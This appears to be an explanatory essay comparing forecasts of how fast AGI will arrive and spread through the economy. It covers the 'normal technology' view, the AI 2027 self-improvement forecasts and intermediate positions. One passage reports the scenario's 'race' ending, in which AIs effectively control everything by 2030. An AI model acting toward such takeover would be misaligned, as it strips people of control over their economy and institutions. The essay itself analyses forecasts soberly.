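Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumping but not turning machinery. It burned so much fuel that it was profitable only where energy was cheap, such as at a coal mine, and it was far too heavy to move a vehicle. Engineers had to solve these problems one by one. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and ships and trains took about a hundred years to appear. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, so engines weren't used for it until the internal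 combustion engine. Railways even increased the number of horses at first, because people still needed them to carry goods between the station and the farm.

Crawford sees AI following the same path, succeeding early at tasks such as writing code and advancing more slowly where reliability is critical. He also compares AI with the two largest economic transitions in history. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so if each transition is faster than the last, AI might take decades.

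Two earlier transitions are too few to establish how long such transitions take. Even if the pattern holds, the end date depends on when the AI transition began. A thirty-year transition would end in 2042 if it began with the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, but in 2052 if it began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Much of the change could also come within a few years near the middle, as on an S-curve.

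Crawford's forecast is also slow only compared with the fastest forecasts. He thinks sustained economic growth of 10% a year or more is possible after the transition. That is far more than the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected even with rapid AI progress.

### Large effects and continued AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will have large effects. In his keynote, Narayanan described it as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* places their expectations about labour towards the more aggressive end of the range of views among economists who study it. If they are right, adoption will be much slower than the leaders of AI companies expect, but perhaps no slower than economists expect.

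Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities continue to improve rapidly. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, apparently because the model had disappointed many people, but they thought this reaction misunderstood their argument. They added that a new breakthrough should not make people more sceptical of it.

By July 2026, Narayanan was arguing that AI's economic potential "is already there" and that a lack of better models was not holding it back. The obstacles he named included unreliability, unwritten professional knowledge, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, and laws that prohibit useful applications. Overcoming them might take a couple of decades. On this account, companies could build AGI within a few years and its adoption could still continue into the 2040s. The argument therefore gives little support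 to the prediction that AGI itself will arrive later than experts expect.

### Self-improving AI

In 2026 much of the debate turned to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, summed up one response as "Recursive Technology ≠ Recursive Adoption". The blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the firm's argument that adoption will still follow an S-curve even if AI accelerates its own development. The firm argued this because organisations find it expensive to integrate a new technology, governments begin to regulate it, and the last adopters gain less from it than the first.

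Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but makes a similar argument. In his keynote, he said the term could describe an AI that tests many small changes and keeps the ones that work, or one that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Neither would remove the need for clinical trials.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research and development AI had automated. Narayanan replied that automating every task would not automate the whole process. People can hand AI the work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they would still do the essential, hard-to-define work between those tasks, and that work would limit the overall pace. He pointed out that AI already writes almost all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster.

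Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, considers self-improvement central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is not central for them, because better technical design cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the AI. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan made a similar exception in 2026, defending the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity.

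The exception for self-improvement weakens the argument that bottlenecks outside the AI will slow adoption, because it makes sense only if a sufficiently capable AI might remove some of those bottlenecks or find a way around them. The exception has also become more relevant. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that some sceptics attributed the improvement to spending on computing power, which was growing even faster.

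### Access and use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption means using software, and that people need time to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks. They are replying to a common objection that an AI company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas electricity needed wires and factories needed new machines. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites OpenAI's "thinking" models, which spend longer on a problem before answering. Almost a year after the first one was released, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

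They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it feels much faster because people have to decide immediately whether to use each new ability. People had years to decide whether to use the internet, while computers became cheaper and more websites appeared.

However, the example of thinking models also supports the objection. GPT-5 automatically chose when to use a thinking model, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this dramatically increased the use of thinking models. OpenAI removed the obstacle with one change to its product. Similar changes could overcome other obstacles caused by confusing products or users' habits, but they would help less in a hospital that has to retrain staff and renegotiate who is liable for mistakes.

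### Competition

Slow adopters may not have decades to adjust if faster competitors can take their customers. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* agrees with Citadel Securities that institutions adapt slowly, but suggests that new firms could replace them. If firms with 5% of an industry's workers used AI heavily and won 40% of its sales, a survey of how many workers use AI would greatly understate how far it had changed the industry.

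The post also mentions evidence that competition can work slowly: very productive firms coexist with much less productive ones in the same industries. New firms have the greatest advantage where customers can easily switch and the product needs no licence. Their advantage is smaller where a public body has no competitors, as with air traffic control, or where everyone must follow the same rules.

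Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always turns AI's abilities into broader benefits. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives legal services as an example. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce more documents, each may have to do more work without resolving the case any sooner. That is a reason to expect smaller economic gains, but it does not imply slow adoption, because the lawyers would have a strong incentive to adopt AI quickly.

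### Work with few safety rules

Much of the economy is not safety-critical, so delays in medicine and driving may be weak evidence about the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) respond in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* with the example of software, where regulation is light and AI has spread exceptionally quickly. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product for which someone is accountable. AI has greatly sped up writing code, but not the other two stages.

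They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code written but only 30% more releases. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes that third eight times faster, the whole job takes about 71% as long (2/3 + 1/24 ≈ 0.71), and output rises by about 41%, which is similar to the study's result. If coding took no time at all, output would rise by only half.

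The conclusion depends heavily on the other two thirds, the time spent on deciding and delivering. If AI halved that time and coding took none, output would triple. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI will not shorten those stages in this way. Once AI can make a decision, that decision stops being a source of competitive advantage, and people move on to harder ones. Teams must also understand their software well enough to take responsibility for it, and today's AI is too unreliable for them to release important code without checking it.

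Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reliability depends on the limits of current AI, so it may not last. They say that even if those limits disappear, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. But some companies or countries may give AI more freedom, and others may feel pressure to follow. The forecast therefore depends partly on political choices, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the view as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

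### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework seems almost tautological to many of its supporters, and they decline to describe the world in 2035 or 2045. The *AI 2027* team, which has since written a joint essay with them, regards this as a weakness. Asked about 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". That prediction is hard to score, and because diffusion usually starts slowly, little change by 2027 would be weak evidence for decades of slow change.

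Software offers an earlier test. If releases and improvements that users value grew nearly as fast as the amount of code, deciding what to build and delivering it would not be the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The same pattern in several other professions within a few years would be stronger evidence against their view.

Narayanan claims that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and working without human supervision. This gives another way to test the prediction of a slow transition. If agents with all three properties were widely and successfully used, that would suggest organisations no longer needed to adapt slowly around human oversight. Widespread but careless use would also count against the prediction, because it would show that liability and professional norms were not holding adoption back. Narayanan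 and Kapoor call the lack of data on poorly supervised, high-stakes use one of the most critical gaps in the evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly beat teams of skilled forecasters using simple software, that would refute the first prediction, but only matching them would not. Even a clear win would mainly show that they had underestimated what AI can do, and adoption could still take decades.

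## The case for a transition within a few years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the recursive self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception will probably happen in 2027. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

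### How AI could speed up its own development

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over the coding first and the decisions later. Each improved model would do more of the work, so the next one would arrive sooner. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, describes this loop in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AXRP podcast.

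Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps. A more capable AI provides more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which also includes the computing power used for experiments. More effort produces a more capable AI. New ideas become harder to find as research advances, so progress accelerates only if the three steps together are strong enough to overcome this.

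A growing speed-up has a much larger effect than a constant one. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research and the speed-up stays at 2. Three years of ordinary progress would take 18 months, and so would the next three. Now suppose the speed-up starts at 2 but doubles after each year's worth of progress. The first year's worth takes six months (12/2), the second takes three (12/4) and the third takes one and a half (12/8). That is 10.5 months for the first three years of progress, and the next three take about 1.3 months. If the doubling never stopped, any amount of progress would take less than a year. Something must eventually stop the doubling, and much of the disagreement is about how soon.

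### The milestones and the model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns this argument into a simulation that gives dates for several milestones, including these four.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automate AI research, with judgement as good as the top human researcher's |
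| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Perform at least as well as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

TED-AI is a stricter standard than AGI, so AGI should arrive no later than TED-AI.

An automated coder lets a company set up experiments faster. A superhuman AI researcher also has "research taste", the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment.

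The model's inputs include growth in computing power and human labour, and the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They also include estimates of how good AI's research taste is, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power would slow experiments. The model runs many simulations with different values for these inputs. Each simulation calculates how far AI automates and speeds up research on AI software, and when AI reaches each milestone. Dates for general abilities, such as those of TED-AI, are much rougher because the model calculates them from AI's research ability.

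In some simulations, superintelligence follows a superhuman AI researcher within months, while in others the acceleration fades until the company obtains more computing power. In December 2025, the model gave a 43% chance, using Lifland's inputs, that superintelligence would come within three years of an automated coder. Lifland's own estimate was 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

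### The forecast of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Their most important evidence was METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. From this they calculated that AI's own contribution had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level.

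If TED-AI arrives by 2028, AGI will come more than twenty years before the LEAP panel's median date and at about the time Amodei predicted in January 2025. The prediction that AGI will arrive later than experts expect would then be badly wrong for the panel's forecast, though nearly right for those of the most optimistic company leaders.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

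| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
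| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, since several rely on information from Anthropic or on METR's estimate. Several of the simple methods also ignore any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. The mid-2028 date could instead be too early, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

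The February date is the least convincing. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the few simulations that matched the new estimate. If the probability was low because the model's structure is wrong, those simulations may also be wrong about what happens next. The researchers looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave later dates.

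Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also made the calculation conditional on METR being right. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, and it guessed that "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If the overall speed-up were only 1.3 times, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.2 times, and there would be much less reason to expect a superhuman researcher in 2027.

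Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much".

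Some of the evidence for faster progress would remain even if AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks. Davidson argues that in that case, either other inputs grew faster or each unit of research effort produced more progress than before. The second would also make it somewhat more likely that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace (an intelligence explosion). But Davidson finds this evidence far from overwhelming and is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating.

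Other people who take the argument seriously also expect later dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI at thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the date greatly. Mother Jones reports that most people in the AI safety community expect the most extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

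### Guesses in the model

The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the values in its model and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which can greatly affect its forecasts. One guess concerns whether each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. The group thinks it should, because AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of any length, which could never happen if every doubling took the same amount of time.

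Suppose the next doubling takes six months. If every later doubling also takes six months, the time horizon doubles ten times in five years, making it about a thousand times as long. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months (6/0.1), so the horizon becomes unlimited after five years. The two assumptions would be hard to tell apart at first, since the second doubling would take 5.4 months rather than six.

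The AI Futures Project replies that people who forecast without a model also rely on guesses, and that a model makes those guesses visible. Anyone who disagrees can enter different values on the project's website. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes. The full forecast gave a 10% chance of a date by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of a date after 2085.

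In August 2026 the group reduced its reliance on time horizons and gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. This is an improvement because the forecast depends less on the assumption that doubling times will shrink. But the speed-up is harder to measure than success on a fixed set of tasks, so the group has partly replaced that assumption with a guess about how much AI speeds up programmers today.

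### Limits on computing power

An AI company with a million tireless researchers might still have to wait for its experiments to run. Researchers often test an idea by training a model, which takes up chips that other experiments could use. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls this the best objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more computing power.

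The AI Futures Model includes this limit. As AI automates more coding, further improvements in coding matter less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. In the fastest simulations, progress keeps accelerating because better research taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. Lifland adds that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* likewise argues that labour can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than economic estimates suggest.

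Davidson notes that the pace of progress at Anthropic recently roughly doubled without faster growth in the computing power used for training. This is some evidence against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. But it does not test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power will eventually cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

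A cap would make little difference at first but a large one later. In the earlier example, a cap of 4 would increase the time needed for three years of progress only from 10.5 months to 12 (6 + 3 + 3), but the following three years of progress would take nine months instead of 1.3. A doubling in the pace of research is therefore weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

Davidson mentions another possible limit, which is that some improved methods may work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover or benefit from them without more computing power. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

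### From coding tests to research

The forecast also relies on measures of coding, which may overstate how much AI helps with research. An Anthropic researcher who produces eight times as much code does not necessarily make eight times as many discoveries. METR (2026) pointed out that some of the extra code may have little research value, for instance because people enjoy producing it with AI.

Even a real gain in researchers' productivity would speed up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Estimates of how much smaller vary widely. The METR note includes a guess that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes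 this, arguing that researchers working about 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace. Without a better estimate of how productivity affects progress, a survey of how much faster staff feel they work can support almost any date for the transition.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises time horizons for measuring clear-cut tasks rather than messy real work, much as Narayanan criticises benchmarks. Naam found that from June to October 2026, the length of task AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. In data from Google, AI also completed much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

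Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports part of this. It estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. But Redwood Research did not see this second gap growing rapidly. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a constant threefold gap would delay AGI by only about eleven months. A growing gap of the kind Naam describes could delay it much longer.

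Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable figures. The AI Futures Project based its forecast largely on Anthropic, so both could be right if AI helps more with research at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google.

The group's estimates of how much AI speeds up research have also changed abruptly. On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that an earlier assessment by the group had put this speed-up at only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted by then. Someone replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it does not show that AI is good at research. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large, quick change suggests that either AI improved very suddenly or the estimates are unreliable.

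### Why slow adoption might not matter at first

In the AI Futures Project's argument, the decisive adopter is the AI company itself, so the argument does not at first depend on the organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adapt slowly. The company can use a model before releasing it, its staff already know how such models fail, and it needs no medical trial or new law to let an AI run an experiment on the company's computers. 80,000 Hours reports that METR's evidence from Anthropic included test scores for three internal models better than any available to the public.

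The loop could therefore run for some time without affecting survey results on how many people or businesses use AI. A hospital that had barely started using chatbots in 2027 could face superintelligence in 2028. Narayanan would object that even an AI company has important work that its staff cannot yet hand over to AI as well-defined tasks. If that work makes up a tenth of the total and AI cannot speed it up, research can become at most ten times faster, which would still be a very large acceleration.

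The scenario's effects on the wider world come later. In the AXRP interview, Lifland describes an intelligence explosion in 2027 followed by an "industrial explosion" in 2028, when AIs build robots that build more robots. In the scenario's "race" ending, AIs effectively control everything by 2030. Competition drives this, because a country that refused to put AI in charge of its industry would fall behind one that did.

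The evidence for this stage is much weaker than that for faster software research. The AI Futures Model does not simulate factories, robots or the rest of the economy. Lifland thinks automating them could make a substantial difference within about a year, but this is a judgement rather than a result of the model. Competition would give governments a strong reason to move quickly, but they would still need materials, electricity and land. A reader could therefore accept the group's forecast for AI research and still expect the economy to take a decade or more to change.

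### The economists' statement

Some economists also think the transition could be unusually fast, for reasons that do not depend on predicting when AI will be able to improve itself. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a short statement (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. Axios reported later that week that nearly 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

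The signatories say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over a "vastly shorter time frame". They mention both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible results. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but that AI might give them "only a few years".

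The statement itself is much more cautious. It gives no probabilities, and "vastly shorter" than the Industrial Revolution could still mean twenty or thirty years. Daron Acemoglu, one of the Nobel laureates who signed, talked about redirecting AI to benefit workers and did not predict when it would transform the economy. An economist could sign the statement and still agree with the average economist in Karger and colleagues' survey that rapid AI progress by 2030 is unlikely. The statement shows that many prominent economists take a fast transition seriously, but not that they expect one.

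The signatories also disagree with the AI Futures Project about what to do. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing of the most advanced development. The economists do not ask for AI development to slow, as IBTimes UK's *AI May Give Us Only a Few Years* notes. They call for research into AI's economic effects and for new incentives, guardrails and institutions. Those preparations could be worthwhile even if a transition within a few years is unlikely, since governments would have little time to make them once it began.

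## The case for a pace between expert and public expectations

The best case for AGI arriving later than experts expect but sooner than the public expects is that the two groups are wrong for different reasons. Experts may expect AGI too soon because the field attracts enthusiasts, companies benefit from predicting early dates, and researchers know little about the industries that would have to adopt it. The public may expect it too late because people underestimate exponential growth and rarely use the best models.

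### People who hold part of the view

80,000 Hours thinks progress will most likely be slower than the leaders of AI companies expect, "but maybe only by a few years". A delay of a few years from the dates the leaders gave in January 2025 would put AGI in the early 2030s.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expected a longer delay. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predicted. He thought this was because models could not learn on the job. Companies were training them in advance to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet, whereas a human worker picks up such skills when a job requires them. Patel expected AI that could automate 95% of knowledge work in "the next decade or two", which is later than company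 leaders predicted but earlier than the LEAP panel's median date for AGI.

Patel did not expect slow adoption once AGI was built, and thought companies would take it on more easily than they hire people. Patel dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for models that lacked the necessary abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor instead describe rapid progress in AI's abilities followed by slow adoption. The transition could be of middling length under either view.

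Patel gave up the later date in November 2026. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. The reasons for the change included METR's report on Anthropic and AI's progress in mathematics. AI struggled with school mathematics competitions in 2024, but had since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does, because a company mainly needs to know whether a new method works and can manage without knowing why.

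A year earlier, Patel had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that lacking this ability makes models less productive. So Patel's views have changed much less on how useful today's models are than on how soon better ones will arrive.

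Andrej Karpathy's outlook may have shifted too. He told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. By December, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, Karpathy was describing AI agents as an earthquake in the programming profession. That remark was about programming, though, and included no new date for AGI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still holds a view between the extremes. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, Erdil gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. Erdil mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about whether AI can keep making itself much better without more computing power or real-world data. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion of this kind within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil also predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat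 any video game on Steam and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

Similarly, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and is abruptly changing engineering and research jobs, but argues that this will not lead to a fast takeoff.

### Why experts may expect AGI too soon

#### Enthusiasts choose the field

People who think AGI is close have more reason to spend their careers on it, and some evidence fits this. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of skilled forecasters who used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group that had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. But OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety had itself given considerably later dates in 2022. Samotsvety's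 members may also have been better informed because of their interest in AI, rather than biased by it.

LEAP offers a better comparison because its industry professionals answered the same questions as its other experts. The two groups gave similar forecasts. If working in the industry made people expect AGI much sooner, their forecasts should have differed, unless the most enthusiastic people in the industry did not join the panel.

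Even at Anthropic, opinion is less uniform than the selection argument might suggest. In *AI #191*, thezvi reports that 58% of the company's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery by 2027, which leaves a large minority who don't. Without answers to the same question from scientists elsewhere, we can't tell how much Anthropic's staff differ from other experts.

#### Companies gain from bold dates

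A company that seems close to AGI can raise money and recruit researchers more easily, and may get more attention from governments. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel laureates in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, knew of no other AI company with an official date and doubted Anthropic's.

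Company leaders give earlier dates than other experts, as Gizmodo noted when LEAP published its first results. They may be exaggerating, but they may also sincerely believe in what they are building or know more about unreleased models. People can also predict early dates without a commercial motive. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who had no AI company to promote. He guessed in 1959 that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989.

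Comparing what leaders tell investors with what they forecast in private would provide better evidence. In one recent case, Anthropic's published figure for its speed-up was lower than an outside estimate. Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR estimated it at roughly two, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also has a reason to be cautious about such figures, because its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration.

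#### Researchers know little about other people's work

Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem they could easily train a model to solve. Patel thought the researcher had overlooked that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist's job includes many such small judgements, so building a separate training process for each would not be worthwhile.

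Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives the example of VideaHealth, a company that sells software for finding cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists welcomed the help, but a coloured overlay persuaded them to buy the software because they could show it to patients, who often leave with a diagnosis and never return for the filling. The company discovered this only by working with dentists. Designers also tend to overlook purchasing rules, compatibility checks and the resistance of staff with settled routines.

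These examples explain how AI researchers could expect adoption too soon, but they do not show how often researchers make this mistake or by how many years. They also have little bearing on when AGI will exist in a laboratory. Economists, who should know more about other industries, do not consistently expect slower adoption than other experts do.

#### Experts who expected too little

AI often exceeded experts' expectations in 2026, which suggests that they are not consistently too optimistic. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled surprised METR's staff, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Redwood had already raised its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%, because several new models had exceeded expectations.

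The gap Naam found between influential forecasts and real work at OpenAI and Google suggests the opposite, but the two findings are compatible. Experts may have underestimated how fast AI would improve on well-defined tasks and overestimated how much it could do in ordinary, messy work. Patel draws the same contrast between impressive models and useful ones. It supports the claim about how fast AGI will be adopted better than the claim about how fast it will be built.

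### Why the public may expect AGI too late

#### Exponential growth

Suppose AI can do three-hour tasks, and the length of task it can do doubles every seven months. After seven months it can do six-hour tasks. Someone who expects a steady gain of three hours every seven months would also predict six hours. After five years, steady gains would give about 29 hours (3 + 3 × 60/7), while doubling would give more than 1,100 (3 × 2^(60/7)), which is over half a working year.

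LEAP's forecasts show something like this. The public and the experts nearly agreed about the end of 2026 and differed only about later dates, so the public's idea of what AI can do now does not seem badly outdated. But people who understand exponential growth and expect it to end soon would give the same answers. The experts also expected growth to slow sharply, so if this is a bias, they probably share it. Both groups would then expect AGI too late, and the first half of the claim would be wrong.

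Digitopoly adds that people overlook how the effects of a technology compound as businesses reorganise around it. Nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, because it grew out of hundreds of thousands of separate experiments. This argument is based on history and does not measure how far the public underestimates such effects.

#### Access to the best models

People who use a weak or old model may judge all AI by it. For example, ChatGPT users rarely chose OpenAI's thinking models in the models' first year. By contrast, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI coding agents most were each using more than $7,000 worth a day by the end of August 2026. Nobody outside the companies can try their strongest internal models, and thezvi notes that the recent acceleration is clear only when those models are included.

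But the delay is fairly short. In *AI #149* (January 2026), thezvi estimated that people who pay nothing for AI are less than a year behind. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, a year-old model would handle tasks about a third as long as the newest one (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3). Someone who judged the trend correctly from that model would give dates only a year too late. The public's median date for eight-hour tasks is seven years later than the experts', so old models can explain only a small part of the gap.

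Frequent use does not always make people expect rapid progress, either. One reader told Patel that he used AI all day in a "real job" and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Though only a single comment, it is a reason to doubt that giving everyone better models would bring public and expert forecasts together. The public's forecast dates for AGI are also not always late, since some American surveys have produced dates that have already passed.

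### Amara's law

People often support the claim with Amara's law, which holds that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says it is unclear when or in what context Amara said it, though colleagues suggest he began making the point in the 1960s or 1970s.

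The idea predates 1978. Futility Closet quotes the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1965 called it "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Bill Gates contrasted two years with ten in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to WIST (2023), a collection of quotations.

The claim assigns one error to experts and the other to the public, whereas Digitopoly argues that both errors in Amara's law come from the same technologists, who concentrate on the technology and neglect the economy around it. They first overlook the obstacles to adoption, then what happens once businesses overcome them. Digital music followed this course. The MP3 format made it easy to share songs online, but there was no workable system of licences and payments. After years of lawsuits and falling revenue, it would have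 been reasonable to think people had exaggerated the format's importance. Over the next two decades, streaming services reorganised the whole industry.

If AI follows Amara's law, experts' near-term forecasts will be too high and their long-term forecasts too low. For example, AI might assist with 12% of work hours in 2030 instead of the 18% LEAP's experts expected, while economic growth might reach 6% in the late 2040s instead of the 2.5% economists expected. The 2030 result would support the claim, but the growth in the 2040s would contradict it because AI's effects would exceed what experts expected.

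The law is also hard to refute because it does not specify when the short run ends. If a ten-year forecast turned out too high, a defender could say that ten years was still the short run.

### Before and after strong AGI

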